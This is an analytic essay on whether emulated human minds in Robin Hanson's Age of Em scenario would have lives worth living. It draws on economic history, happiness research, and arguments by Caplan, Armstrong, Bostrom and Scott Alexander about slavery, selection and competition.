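Industrialisation turned out far better, though the first two generations of British factory workers saw little of the benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the difference went to profits. Other historians, using different price data, find somewhat larger wage gains. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker.

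Health also lagged. Life expectancy in England stayed at about forty from the 1820s to the 1860s, and in the largest industrial cities it was closer to thirty. Military and prison records suggest that people born between 1825 and 1850 grew up shorter than their parents. Historians dispute how much shorter, because the kind of man who joined the army changed with the job market.

After that, nearly everything improved, but growth may not deserve all the credit. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, argues that longer lives came from the spread of medical and sanitary knowledge and did not depend on national income. This probably understates what growth did, since richer cities could afford sewers and clean water sooner. But the benefit to workers depended partly on politics. Decades of growth passed in Britain before most workers saw much benefit, and governments in north-western Europe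 did not introduce worker protections and safety nets until more than a century after industrialisation began.

The recovery in British wages also had an economic cause that would be missing in an em economy. In Allen's account, wages caught up once factory owners had built up enough capital, because each worker then had more equipment. Unlike British factories, those in an em economy could make more workers, so a growing stock of machines would not make labour scarce.

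### Whether higher incomes make people happier

For the past few decades, researchers have been able to ask people how happy they are. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people report being happier than poorer people at any given time, but a country's average happiness does not seem to rise as the country gets richer. The usual explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours' incomes and their own past income, so if everyone's income doubles, nobody becomes richer relative to their neighbours.

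O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, defends this finding with data from up to 123 countries. By the largest estimate from their work, a country would need to grow one percentage point faster for about a century to gain one point of average happiness on a ten-point scale. This is not a small effect, because the extra growth would make the country only about 2.7 times richer than it would otherwise have been. That works out to roughly 0.7 points for every doubling of income.

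Easterlin and O'Connor's preferred estimates are much lower. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* (2022) converts them to 0.07 and 0.17 points per doubling, and shows that they are fragile. Easterlin and O'Connor exclude countries that moved from socialism to capitalism, including China. Excluding India as well raises the higher estimate from 0.17 to 0.3, and so does using happiness scores from 2020 instead of 2019.

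Researchers disagree about whether economic growth makes people in poor countries happier. In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) used surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. They found that people in poor countries became happier as incomes rose, but that income had no clear effect in rich countries after accounting for factors such as health and social support. O'Connor objects that their method picks up short-run swings in income and happiness instead of long-run trends. He gives the counterexample of Nigeria, where income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 but life satisfaction fell. However, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven looked only at surveys spanning at least 20 years and still found a considerable correlation between growth and happiness across 48 countries.

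Someone who rates their life a seven today may have a much better life than someone who gave the same rating in 1955, because people's idea of a ten has changed. Prati and Senik, in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, corrected for this partly by using people's ratings of their own past lives, and found that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s. Memory is an imperfect guide, but their result makes it hard to treat flat survey scores as proof that nothing improved.

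More money probably makes poor people happier, and it does less for people who are already rich. This seems bad for Hanson's scenario, because ems on subsistence wages would be poor. But much of the benefit poor people get from money comes from buying food, medicine and shelter, which ems don't need. If poverty hurts because people compare themselves with others, ems might also suffer less than their wages suggest, because Hanson expects almost all working ems to earn about the same. They would still see some ems and biological humans with vastly more wealth.

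### Contentment on very little

Hanson begins his defence of subsistence lives in *The Age of Em* by noting that most humans before the industrial era lived at about this level, as have almost all animals. Anyone who thinks low pay makes an em's life not worth living therefore seems committed to saying the same about most of the people who ever lived. That conclusion is hard to accept if poor people turn out to be fairly content.

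The best recent evidence for this kind of contentment comes from Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*. They interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries, including herders in Mongolia, fishing communities in Tanzania and Indigenous villages in the Amazon. Only 64% of the households received any cash during the study. They asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10.

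The average answer was 6.8, though most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 in the western highlands of Guatemala. Four sites scored above 8, as high as the richest countries. Wealthier households were slightly more satisfied, but differences in household wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between people, much less than which village they lived in.

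These scores should be discounted somewhat. The rich countries' scores they are compared with come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst to the best possible life. The simpler question about satisfaction tends to produce higher scores than the ladder, by 0.3 to 0.6 points in earlier comparisons and by a full point in the latest. *Happy just because* (2021) found scores only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, and warns that cultures differ in how people express happiness.

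People with low cash incomes can also live above bare subsistence. Galbraith and colleagues cite an earlier study of 33 similar communities, where people earned about $590 a year in cash but had a total income of about $2,170, including the value of what they grew and gathered. They also had relatives nearby, land they knew well and often a good deal of control over their own time. An em working twelve hours a day for a few times the cost of its hardware might have a comparable income but little else in common with them.

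Surveys like this miss some of the worst parts of poverty. The interviewers spoke only to heads of households, so the results leave out children, dependent relatives and people who had already died. A mother who has lost two children may sincerely call herself satisfied, but her answer does not include what the children lost. The scale also has no point that marks a life worth living, so someone who answers "three" may be very glad to be alive. The study is good evidence that people can be content with little money, but weaker evidence that life at the edge of survival is usually good.

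### Growth in people and growth in income

Income per person rises only when output grows faster than population. Under farming, population kept up with output, so thousands of years of growth left most people about as poor as before. In the twentieth century, output grew about 37-fold while population nearly quadrupled, which left the average person roughly ten times richer. Hanson points out that wealth began to outgrow population only in the last century or so.

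The gap could close again. Assadi argues that if there is any limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population could then catch up. On that view, modern prosperity will be brief, and the em scenario would end it much sooner. At a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, someone asked Hanson whether falling wages were compatible with rapid growth. He said they were, because the number of ems would rise much faster than wages fell. If total pay doubled ten times while the number of ems doubled thirteen times, total pay would be about a thousand times higher, but each em would earn an eighth as much as before.

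Biological humans who owned shares could still get richer, since their population would grow slowly. The twentieth century is a poor guide to whether ems would get richer too. Output grew faster than population then because raising a child takes about twenty years and people in rich countries chose to have fewer children. Copying an em takes almost no time, and a few ems willing to be copied many times would be enough for the em population to keep up with output.

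## Evidence on whether emulated people would be glad to live

Ems on subsistence pay might still enjoy their lives, and Hanson expects that most would. "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," Hanson writes on the website for *The Age of Em*. His case comes down to four steps:

1. Employers copy unusually productive people.
2. Productive people tend to be happier than others.
3. Virtual life removes hunger, pain, sickness and dirt.
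4. Most ems therefore have lives worth living, meaning lives that are better for them than no life at all.

Removing hunger and sickness is mostly a matter of programming, since a virtual body doesn't have to include them. According to a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, ems also "need not suffer" exhaustion or sudden unexpected death, and could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. These are only possibilities, and someone who controls the software would still have to choose them. A pleasant virtual body also would not prevent grief, loneliness or failure, and ems would keep the human motives that make those things hurt.

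So a lot depends on whether productive people really are happier.

### Experiments on mood and output

Making people happier seems to make them work better for a while. Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, paid people for each piece of work they completed. In three kinds of experiment, they cheered up a randomly chosen group, for example with a comedy clip, and that group got about 12% more done. Because the choice was random, good work could not have caused the good mood. In a fourth study, among people who had been through a bereavement or an illness in the family, the less happy ones also got less done.

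Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, looked for the same effect in a real job. They followed 1,793 sales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months. Every Thursday, the workers got an emailed survey on how happy they had felt that week, which they answered by clicking one of five faces.

The researchers used local weather to estimate how workers' happiness affects sales. Comparing happy weeks with unhappy ones would mislead, because good sales can cheer people up and a hectic week can wear them down. Rain, snow and fog near a call centre lowered its workers' mood, but customers phoned from all over the country, so the local weather should not have affected what they wanted to buy. Each extra daily report of bad weather lowered that week's happiness by about 0.025 points on the five-point scale and sales by about 0.6%.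 Dividing 0.6% by 0.025 gives about 24% more sales for each point of happiness.

The true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 45%. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre, the published version of the study puts the gain at 12% for each point on a finer scale, from 0 to 10, which is roughly the same effect. The gain was larger when workers had to persuade a customer to upgrade or renew than when they took routine orders. Bellet and colleagues also discuss a 2018 paper by Coviello and colleagues that found the opposite for speed: American call-centre workers in better moods got through fewer calls.

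Two other results from the British study are awkward for Hanson's argument. Workers chose the least happy face more often than any other, though they were doing their jobs well enough to keep them. And when a worker answered twice as many calls, happiness fell by nearly 0.2 points. By the study's estimate, a drop that size would reduce sales by about 5%. The extra calls would probably bring in far more than that, so an employer who cared only about sales would choose the busier, unhappier worker.

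These experiments also compare the same person in better and worse moods, while Hanson's argument compares productive people with everyone else, so the results are more useful for predicting how spurs would feel during their short lives than for testing his argument. An employer could save an em when it was rested and cheerful, then start each day's spurs from that file. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, imagined an em who spends a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks with a motivational coach, then saves a copy to use for every big job. If a good mood adds 12% to output and competition has cut profits to almost nothing, employers would almost have to do something like this.

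Many spurs would therefore probably start work feeling good, at least in jobs where mood helps. But the commenter doubted that anyone would call this a life worth living if a company owned the em and ran only the saved copy, which would forever restart from the same moment without knowing it.

### When employers can choose anyone in the world

In a 2001 review, Timothy Judge and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.3 between job satisfaction and job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation is modest, and many excellent workers are miserable. But employers in Hanson's scenario would choose only about a thousand people from the whole world, and with selection that extreme, even a weak correlation can make those chosen much more satisfied with their work than the average person.

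Suppose employers copied the 1,000 most productive of eight billion people, and that productivity and happiness both followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 that held even at the extremes. The chosen people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) They would average 0.3 × 5.3, or about 1.6, standard deviations above the mean in happiness. Only about one in twenty would be less happy than the average person. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the group would be about half a standard deviation happier than average.

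This supports Hanson's view more than the modest correlation suggests, but selection could lower happiness just as easily. If employers selected equally strongly for a trait with a correlation of −0.1 with happiness, they would get people half a standard deviation less happy than average. To succeed, an em would need talent, a tolerance for long hours and low pay, and a willingness to be copied many times. Nobody knows how the last two traits relate to happiness among extremely able people.

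The correlation between happiness and performance may also disappear among the best performers. In ordinary workplaces, some of it presumably exists because unhappy people are ill, distracted or in the wrong job. Few people with those problems become Olympic champions, so happiness may be a poor predictor of which champion performs best.

In *The Future of Slavery*, an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson notes that neurotic people, who are prone to anxiety and low moods, are less productive, which is a reason to expect fewer anxious ems. But a thousand clans, each copied from one person, would have to supply trillions of ems, so each clan would have billions of members on average. If employers picked one capable but deeply unhappy person to copy, there could be billions of deeply unhappy ems.

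Another argument that ems would be happy comes from evolution. A certain average level of happiness seems to have helped human minds work well in the past, so perhaps a similar level would help ems. In a passage that appears in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help modified emulations in virtual reality. His doubt applies most strongly to ems with altered minds, since an unaltered copy would keep its human capacity for happiness whether or not that capacity was still useful.

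### Wanting to live without enjoying it

Hanson predicted in 1994 that most emulated people would quickly come to value life even when it was hard or short. The people who wanted such lives would make most of the copies, so this could happen without anyone changing their mind.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, objected to this on the forum LessWrong, arguing that copying selects minds that cling to life and keep working, but may not enjoy either. In the example of the contract lawyer, a rival drives her out of the market by accepting less pay. The rival may love contract law so much that she needs little else, or she may be terrified of not existing. Clients pay the same price in either case, and the market fills with copies of whoever accepts less pay.

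There is good evidence that wanting and enjoying depend on partly separate systems in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues judge whether rats enjoy a taste by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, much as human babies do. When the researchers destroyed nearly all of some rats' dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths. Mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without appearing to like it more. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, could make rats eat eagerly while they showed more signs of disgust.

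In ordinary life, people also don't always want what would make them happiest. In a post that Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *The Opposite of What Robin Says*, Hanson himself notes that people expect to choose money over sleep, friends or a shorter commute, even when they think the choice will make them less happy.

None of this shows that ems would be miserable. The cases in which wanting separated so completely from enjoying involved brain damage, a mutation or an electrode, and ems copied from healthy people would start with both systems intact. Hanson also argued, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong reading-group post, that if a large fraction of people would accept low wages for their copies, little selection would be needed to find such people. Their ems could have fairly ordinary attitudes to life.

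The mental tweaks that Hanson expects make Armstrong's worry more serious, because a tweak that made ems more driven without increasing their enjoyment would sell as well as one that did both. Scott Alexander's fear of drugged and altered workers is closely related.

### Were most past lives worth living?

Hanson replied to Armstrong by pointing to the past, much as he does when defending subsistence pay in *The Age of Em*. Hanson said that if Armstrong thought most past lives were not worth living, Armstrong must see people like himself as a rare exception and would above all want to stop change so that people like him stay in charge.

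Armstrong answered that he would have preferred past lives to be better rather than more numerous. He wanted a future with more excitement, freedom and fun, not an end to change, and he would accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or himself if that was necessary to avoid mass subsistence. On whether his own existence justified his ancestors' suffering, he thought a moral theory only had to be consistent about choices that someone could still make, which excludes choices about the past.

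That answer is reasonable as a guide to action, but it doesn't answer Hanson's factual question. Evolution also favoured creatures that clung to life, so if selection makes an em's wish to live worthless as evidence, it should make ours worthless too. A better reply is that we can also ask people how satisfied they are, which we can't yet do with ems. Galbraith and colleagues asked people with very little cash, and most gave fairly high scores.

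Another participant in the thread, a 56-year-old translator, showed why the wish to go on living is weak evidence about a whole life. She didn't want to die, since she had a husband and a cat she loved and a holiday to look forward to. But if someone offered to create another person to live the same 56 years, she would ask why anyone would want to. A person can have good reasons to continue a life they would not have chosen to start. Employers who make ems are starting lives, and the ems' objection to being switched off would not be enough to show that those lives were worth starting.

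Hanson compared a future with only biological humans to one that also had trillions of ems with a similar quality of life, and the second sounded good to him. But he assumed that the ems' quality of life would be similar, which is the point in dispute.

### Caplan's obedient workers

Bryan Caplan accepted most of Hanson's premises for the sake of argument and drew a darker picture of em life from them. In his Econlib review, he first asks why employers who could choose a tiny number of people to copy from the whole population wouldn't pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics with almost no personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson's detailed predictions about how ems would make friends, form groups and argue would then be mostly wrong.

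Hanson disagreed in *The Future of Slavery*. Research on hiring and on what buyers once looked for in slaves puts little emphasis on docility. In the personality studies he consulted, docile people tended to be more agreeable, which helps at work, but also more neurotic and less open to new ideas. Hanson thinks that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that few of them are meek. The two economists never settled this. Caplan checked five random pages of Hanson's book and judged them 80% wrong. Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that he counted 63% from Caplan's notes, and that about half of that came from Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like.

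Even if Caplan is right about selection, obedient ems need not be unhappy. A workaholic who is content to serve may enjoy life more than a brilliant rebel, depending on why the workaholic works so hard. A commenter on Overcoming Bias distinguished workaholics who love their jobs from those who use work to cope with something painful. Both work long hours, so an employer who looked only at output would copy them equally.

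Caplan's second criticism is more serious for the ems' welfare. Owners could use the software that spares ems hunger and pain to inflict them instead. Caplan asks why owners wouldn't threaten ems with the suffering Hanson says they need not endure, and sometimes carry out the threat so that other ems believed it. He doubts that ems would be conscious, so he sees no victim here. If they would be conscious, their welfare would depend partly on how often owners wanted to do this.

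### Would slavery pay?

Hanson's main answer to the fear of slavery is that low wages would make it unprofitable, since nobody gains much by enslaving a worker whose free wage barely covers food and shelter. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* takes this idea from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. According to Krugman, serfdom had faded in crowded Western Europe by 1300, while Russian landlords tied peasants to the land after new territory opened up and made labour scarce.

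Hanson imagines ems that cost $10 a year to run and earn a market wage of $100. The $90 difference would tempt criminals to secretly run ems as slaves. If the wage fell to nearly $10, most of that temptation would disappear. He therefore warns that a minimum wage or a limit on copying, meant to protect ems, could make slavery more attractive.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how close wages get to costs. At the contract lawyer's wage of $8,000, an owner who kept everything above hardware and loan payments would gain $2,000 a year from each em. If pay fell to $6,500, the gain would be $500, and the cost of guarding the ems might use that up. But at Hanson's upper limit for wages, $20,000 in the example, an owner would gain $14,000 a year per em, or $140 million a year from 10,000 copies.

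The low profits from slavery also offer limited comfort, because they mean that free ems have almost nothing an owner could take. A free em could still choose its employer, which Hanson thinks matters a great deal. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, he wrote that most humans have been poor, but a typical poor person's life was not like a slave's. A poor em could also cut its costs by running more slowly, which would keep some ems out of debt and bondage.

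The argument also assumes that slaves produce no more than free workers. If fear of pain raised output, owners would profit from it even at the lowest possible wages. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias added that if pain made people work better, ems who volunteered for torture would outcompete those who refused, so the practice could spread without slavery.

Hanson says the threat of pain rarely makes workers more productive, except in routine physical labour. *The Future of Slavery* describes how owners used pain to make slaves row galleys, dig silver and pick cotton. They tended to give slaves in complex jobs more freedom and some income of their own, because those slaves had more chances to do bad work on purpose. Hanson expects most jobs for emulated people to be complex. He concedes that plantation slaves probably produced more under threat of pain, though it made their lives worse,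 which shows that workers can be productive without being happy.

Caplan replies that research on motivation covers workers who can quit. He offers Stalin's nuclear scientists as proof that terror can motivate even brilliant people. Their case is a poor test because Soviet spies had given them much of the American bomb design, and the Americans who built the first bomb did so without facing execution if they failed.

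His argument about information is better. Owners who punish everyone below a high quota will mostly punish people who could not have done more, which was one reason to offer rewards instead. Copying solves this problem. Caplan suggests on Econlib that an owner could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and record what they achieve. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy and hurt any that fall short.

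Peter McCluskey pointed out in the comments that this works only if the task stays much the same. An owner who checked on typical ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of the ems' time. The owner could appoint ems as overseers, and McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers. Such sympathy would not be much protection, since plantation owners found enslaved people to oversee others.

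On the whole, Hanson's argument is stronger for creative work and Caplan's is stronger for repetitive work. AI would probably take over the repetitive work first, leaving fewer jobs where coercing ems made sense.

### Why volunteers do not settle it

The first scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson expects the first ems to be people who agreed to the procedure. Overcoming Bias' *Imagine A Mars Boom* compares them to a thousand top workers whom rival companies want to send to Mars on one-way trips. If the workers expected slavery on arrival, the best would refuse to go. Hanson concludes that the workers on Mars would be free, rich and famous, and that early ems would be too.

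This probably protects the first ems while they are few and hard to replace, but it does less for their copies. A volunteer can trust the company that scans her and still have no control over who holds her file ten years later. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion also noted that egoists who do not identify with their copies might agree to be copied regardless of what happened to the copy.

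Hanson admits that there would be no shortage of slaves where slavery was legal, because copies of a single enslaved em could fill every slave job in the economy. He takes some reassurance from history, in which slaves were usually a minority, and gives a figure of about 10% for both the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) responded that some statements in Hanson's survey of this history were wrong. The American figure looks too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were slaves in 1860.

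Ems would lack one protection that some slaves had. Hanson says American owners had strong reasons to keep their slaves alive after the law banned imports. But someone who owned an em's file could work a copy until it broke down, then start another from the saved version at almost no cost.

### Stolen minds and repeated experiments

Some people would hurt ems out of revenge or cruelty, for extortion, or as religious punishment, whatever wages ems earned. If a thief ran 1,000 copies of an em at 1,000 times human speed for one weekend, the copies would together live through about 5,500 years.

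*Min Em Wage Enslaves?* says that finding hidden slaves might require continually inspecting every object that could contain a computer. Even that might fail, since inspectors could find a computer but encryption can keep them from seeing what it is running. The best protection may be the high cost of hardware, because djbinder thinks an em would need thousands of processors today, and that many are hard to hide. That protection would disappear if hardware became as cheap as Hanson's scenario requires.

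A saved mind also allows experiments that are impossible on biological people. An interrogator could question an em, restore it to its earlier state, and try a different threat or lie until one worked. The em could not learn from earlier attempts because it would not remember them. A company could use the same method to find the lowest wage an em would accept, or a sales pitch it could not resist. Each copy might suffer little in these cases, but the em's consent would mean very little because the company would have rehearsed the conversation hundreds of times.

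Poverty could lead ems to accept worse treatment. The participant in the *Superintelligence 18* thread who raised the problem of egoists also thought that ems facing starvation would consent to extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in terrible pain.

### Faulty emulations

The people most likely to suffer from emulation may be those emulated before the technology works properly. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected most "proto-uploads", brain models that are not quite good enough, to go mad or attempt suicide. He gave the example of a model that failed to reproduce how hormones regulate emotion.

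Engineers would probably have to make and test many such models, adjusting the numbers after each failure, perhaps thousands of times from the same scan. A badly damaged emulation might suffer without being able to say so, or it might scream without feeling anything, and engineers could not easily tell which. They would also be testing emulated mice and monkeys, which could not describe their experience even if undamaged.

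In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes, as a precaution, assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original creature and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get at least as much protection as a laboratory mouse. Sandberg adds that some protections are easier to provide in software, because researchers could block an emulation's pain without the side effects of drugs. It is less clear that they could block terror or confusion without altering the behaviour they wanted to study.

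In Hanson's scenario, working ems would far outnumber faulty emulations. But if people make ems only by choice and in small numbers, failed attempts could be a large share of all the emulated minds that ever exist.

### What today's workers cannot tell us

The call-centre workers could go home, complain, fall ill or resign, which ems may not be able to do. The happiest and most productive people alive have friends who are not copies of themselves, and none of them has worked for several centuries or started a day knowing that it would end in deletion. Nobody has studied how people feel in the last hour of such a day, whether or not the deletion counts as a death. Expert forecasts of digital welfare cannot supply this evidence, because the experts have not observed any ems either.

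Asking ems whether they were glad to live would help, but their answers could be misleading. Employers would prefer workers who said they were happy and would copy them more often, so Hanson's contented ems and Armstrong's frightened ones might both say that it was good to be an em. Answers would be more reliable from ems who had nothing to lose by answering honestly, such as those who had a guaranteed income and could choose freely between working, resting, pausing and ending their lives.

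Researchers could also record all of an em's brain activity, which they can't do with any living animal today. If neuroscientists could identify which patterns go with enjoyment and which go with wanting, they could check whether an em who begged for more work was enjoying it.

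## Whether competition would remove what people value

The first ems would have ordinary human minds, so they would care about friends, jokes, music and rest as much as their originals did. Whether later ems would still care depends on which ems make the most copies. If caring about such things costs money, ems who care less will multiply faster.

### How copying restarts selection

Natural selection can change a population's values only if children inherit their parents' values and some values lead to more children. Among humans this happens slowly and unreliably, because each generation takes decades and children often reject what their parents believe. In 1994, Hanson argued that our values therefore suit our distant ancestors' world better than they suit ours. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Selection would eventually raise their birth rates if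 conditions stayed the same for long enough, but conditions keep changing.

Ems would inherit values perfectly, and new copies would need no childhood or training. Hanson therefore expected selection on values to become a powerful force in history again. He thought investors would speed it up by looking for capable people with extreme and flexible values, because they would be the most likely to repay loans for new copies.

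Much of this selection would happen almost at once, because as wages fell, only the few ems willing to work for the least would keep making copies. After that, values could change only as fast as individual ems changed with age or hardship. Hanson mentioned quicker methods, such as repeatedly experimenting on copies with the equivalent of drugs or even torture. He did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought someone would do it if it worked.

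Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, the winners would be ems whose choices earned the best long-term return for all their copies. Ems who disliked making copies would become rarer. So would ems who made them just for company, because copies that earn little cannot pay for more copies. Winning ems would keep only the leisure that made them more productive. They would also be relaxed about death. If a venture would probably bankrupt a copy but might make a fortune, an em who accepted the copy's likely deletion would do better on average than one who refused. Hanson thought the wish to have children would be the hardest to change, although children would be a poor investment when anyone could copy a trained adult.

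Suppose two clans start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and doubles its wealth every month. The other spends a tenth of its income on music, holidays and other things that earn nothing, so it grows nine-tenths as fast. The second clan would hold 30% of their combined wealth after a year, 16% after two years and 1.5% after five. In an economy that doubled every twenty years, the fall to 1.5% would take 1,200 years. With monthly doubling, Hanson's em era of a year or two would be long enough to make such habits much rarer, but not to end them.

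Even the second clan would become about 1,800 times richer in the first year alone, so it would not be dying out. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, still counts a shrinking share as a disaster, because faster-growing competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom mainly argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so until now. Our history is weak evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it survived, and would see a long record of success. Progress could also stop in the future even if it was inevitable in the past.

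In one of his scenarios, ems begin to rent skills instead of keeping them. An em that needs arithmetic only for its accounts could rent it from a specialist firm. It might then rent language, and later the ability to manage its own life. The rented modules would be parts of other ems' minds, trained to common standards so that they could work together. Ems who insisted on doing everything themselves would lose business to those who didn't. Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only modules trading with one another.

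This economy could be very rich and inventive, but Bostrom thinks it might contain no one who is conscious. We don't normally suppose that a company feels anything beyond what its employees feel, or that a surgeon who removes a small part of a patient's brain harms that part. A society made up only of things like companies and parts of brains would have no one to enjoy its wealth.

Bostrom does not claim that this will happen. Abilities may work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, if a module for mathematics has to work closely with the modules for language and planning. Companies similarly keep many tasks in-house because dealing with outsiders is costly. But bundles of that size may be best only for brains made of neurons, which cannot swap parts or send large amounts of data to each other. AI also makes the early steps away from such bundles easier, since an em could rent translation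 or arithmetic from software that was never part of anyone's mind.

The final step, from strange minds to no conscious minds, is the least certain. Competition would remove consciousness only if an unconscious process could do the same work with fewer resources, and nobody knows whether one could.

Peter McCluskey, replying to worries like Bostrom's, asks whether ems would lose what matters all at once or gradually. If they lost it in one step that everyone could detect, people would at least know what they were giving up. Some might find they had cared about it only in the abstract, just as people who feared that cameras would steal their souls stopped worrying once cameras became useful. McCluskey worries more about gradual loss. An em might give up a millionth of what it values to double its supply of the rest. Each such trade would look good, but enough of them would leave the em with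 nothing it values.

McCluskey doubts that anyone needs to prevent every bad trade, since most laws keep crime tolerable without eliminating it. If a change to an em's mind makes it only slightly more efficient, altered ems will spread slowly, and others could wait to act until altered ems make up perhaps 1% of the population. Waiting would not work if scanning a brain itself destroyed what matters, because ems would have such a large advantage over biological humans that nobody could stop them at 1%. It also requires inspectors to be able to understand the inner workings of almost any software.

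### Why people have leisure now

Ems might stay conscious and still lose most of what makes life enjoyable. In Bostrom's other scenario, the most competitive way to live is non-stop, repetitive work, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". McCluskey is less troubled by this, because engineers might design minds that enjoy working. Bostrom would reply that even ems who enjoyed their work would miss out on love, humour, art and friendship, which many people value for their own sake.

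People today have time for such things partly because they do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Anyone who wanted that would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity. Bostrom calls our situation an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires evolved under older conditions and have not yet adapted to the new ones, though they might eventually. The Hutterites, a religious community who reject birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman, and if nothing changed, a group like that would eventually outnumber everyone else.

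Unrestricted copying would push incomes down and leave less time for leisure, and Bostrom argues that a guaranteed income would not prevent this. Suppose a government promised every em enough to live on, and this took 1% of total output at first. If the economy doubled every month and the number of ems doubled every week, keeping the promise would take all output after about nine weeks. In practice, the government would run out of hardware for new ems and would have to break its promise or stop the copying.

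Colonising space would not solve the problem. A civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, while a population growing at a steady rate increases exponentially. If ems already occupied everything within 100 light years, another 10,000 years of expansion at light speed would give them about a million times as much space. If their population grew by 1% a year over that period, it would become about 10^43 times as large.

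The guarantee fails because it pays for each copy. A government could instead pay a fixed sum to each person scanned, which all of that person's copies would share. This would keep the cost down, but the copies could still multiply until none had enough. Alternatively, anyone making a copy might have to set aside enough money to support it. That could work, but it is a limit on copying, and someone would have to enforce it.

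Play and art might also survive because they let ems show off. Animals and people often do this in ways that only the fit or rich can manage. A peacock must be healthy to survive with a huge tail, so peahens have good reason to prefer him. Humour, music and perhaps even consciousness might persist among ems as hard-to-fake signs of ability.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that showing off would preserve what people value. Much display in nature is about attracting mates, and ems need no mates to reproduce. An auditor might also be able to inspect an em's mind directly, much as lenders today read bank statements instead of judging a customer's wealth by his watch. Even if showing off continued, it might not be worth having, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

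### Ems on stimulants

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* accepts most of Hanson's forecast but argues that ems would not stay recognisably human for long. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desire to save time. Alexander, a psychiatrist, points out that a high enough dose of an ordinary antidepressant can already do this, and he expects ems to do it almost immediately.

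He then considers stimulants, which help people concentrate but can cause addiction and damage their health. An em has no body to harm, and its owner can restore a damaged mind from a backup. Software could also apply the drug's effect only to the parts of the brain that need it. Alexander fears that employers would permanently keep every worker on the equivalent of a stimulant, and raise the dose if someone's thoughts drifted to philosophy.

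The reward system is the part of the brain that makes an action feel worth repeating. An em with a switch for its own reward system could feel satisfied whenever it liked, so leisure would become irrelevant. If an employer controlled the switch, the em might never want to think about anything but its task. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least wish for something else.

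Alexander thinks this process ends in an economy that serves no one. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its boss wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces its staff, inventor and boss with cheaper software. Banks run by software replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated factories. Each replacement raises profits and output keeps growing, but the company no longer makes anything for anyone. Alexander considers an economy of heavily modified ems almost the same, with workers who resemble humans only in outline.

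His verdict is milder than this suggests. Such an economy might contain no conscious thought, or minds in constant artificial pleasure, and he could regard either as morally neutral. Ordinary humans might live comfortably in enclaves on their investment income. He considers that much better than we have any right to expect, as long as the surrounding economy left the enclaves alone.

### Hanson's reply

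In his blog post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. He argued that breaks make even highly motivated people more productive, and that letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances and handle office politics. Love and sex help people form lasting relationships. Hanson's best example is Alexander himself, who wrote long, careful essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist, and whom an employer would want to copy many times, much as he is.

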